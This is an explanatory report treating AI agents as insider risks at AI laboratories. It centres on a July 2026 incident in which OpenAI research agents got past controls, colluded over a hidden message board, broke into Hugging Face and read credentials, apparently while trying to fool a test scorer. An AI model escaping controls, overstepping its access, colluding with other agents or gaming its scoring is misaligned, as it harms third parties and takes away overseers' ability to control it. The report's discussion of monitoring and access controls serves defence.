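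OpenAI concluded from an incident in July 2026 that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Commercial models have safeguards against being used for such attacks, but staff at a laboratory may be able to use an internal version without them. The company can record what employees ask an internal model but not what they ask an open model running at home, although in that case the employee still has to get the model or its instructions into the company's systems.

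AI agents may help a thief compress the weights or find a badly guarded copy, but they don't remove a limit on outgoing data. Fifty agents working through one employee's account share that employee's quota. The limit fails only if the laboratory gives each agent its own quota and doesn't cap the total.

### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, without any human telling them to.

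Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, and it does not report any theft of model weights. Afterwards it locked down the weights of the internal research model responsible for most of the attack and moved the copies to restricted storage.

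Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked part of this account during six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened there.

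OpenAI missed several warnings. It says an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an independent researcher found signs of agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

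One basic weakness was that OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for a shared service. RAND restricts account sharing among employees even at SL1, partly because a shared account makes it hard to tell who did what.

### The case for treating agents as insiders

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that an insider is anything with authorised access whose actions could harm the organisation, intentionally or not. AI models increasingly meet both conditions. They now run on classified US military networks, and in experiments some have tried to sabotage work, blackmail people or copy their own weights. Apollo Research, which studies such behaviour, acknowledges that models may not act this way in real use.

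Most American rules on insider risk refer to a person, and the industrial security rule for defence contractors defines insiders as personnel. An organisation could therefore comply fully without monitoring its AI agents. Apollo Research recommends testing models in the specific setting where they will be deployed, monitoring them continuously and deciding in advance what behaviour should lead to loss of access.

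In *Beware of double agents* (2025), Microsoft had also warned that some workplace AI agents might become "double agents". But it thought proper controls could protect against this, and advised organisations to treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat".

Evidence for this view predates the July incident. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The assessment was not fully independent, because the companies could redact material and could withdraw without public notice.

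In a rogue deployment, the agents could use the model on the company's own servers, so the weights would never have to leave. A cap on outgoing data would not stop this, but controls on who can start a job on those servers might.

The incident also included something close to recruitment. One agent wrote in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. According to OpenAI, agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. An outsider who could get instructions to an agent might exploit the same weakness, much as a human recruiter does by pretending to be somebody else. But some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

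### Where the comparison with employees fails

The agents' attack seems to have grown out of attempts to fool the software that scored the test, rather than from any of the usual human motives for theft. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but METR reports that they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

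An insider threat programme that looks for debts and grievances would have missed this, because the warning sign was a task that the agents could not complete honestly. In one way this is easier to fix than human greed, because a laboratory can remove broken tasks and reward models for stopping. OpenAI says it is now expanding training of this kind.

Deterrence also works less well on AI agents, which have no shares to lose and cannot go to prison. Training can make a model less likely to break rules, but it does so by changing the model, whereas the threat of punishment is meant to deter employees who still want to steal. The law can still deter the person who runs the agent if investigators can show what that person told it to do.

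A laboratory can vet a model by putting it through thousands of staged temptations, which it could never do with an employee. But the results may apply only to the setup it tested. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A model that passes in that setup could still be dangerous in a research experiment. A newly released model also has almost no record for colleagues to judge, unlike a long-serving employee.

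Agents also act together more readily than employees do. A human thief has to find accomplices one by one, and each approach is a risk. Copies of one model share the same training, so a situation that leads one to break the rules may lead many others to do the same. More than half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, a higher share than a human recruiter could expect. A laboratory therefore shouldn't treat approvals from two copies of the same model as independent.

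Continuous monitoring raises fewer privacy objections for agents than for people, and a company can stop an agent without a disciplinary hearing. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole process can take up to an hour, which is barely fast enough to interrupt a 67-minute transfer of a 500 GB model. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

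Laboratories also need to decide how agents fit into rules written for people. RAND's caps limit how many people can access the weights, so a laboratory could stay within the limit of 50 while hundreds of agents held their own credentials. Counting every account that can reach the weights would close this gap. The two-person rule needs a similar change. If an engineer writes a change and an agent under the engineer's control approves it, the system records two approvals, but only one person has made the decision.
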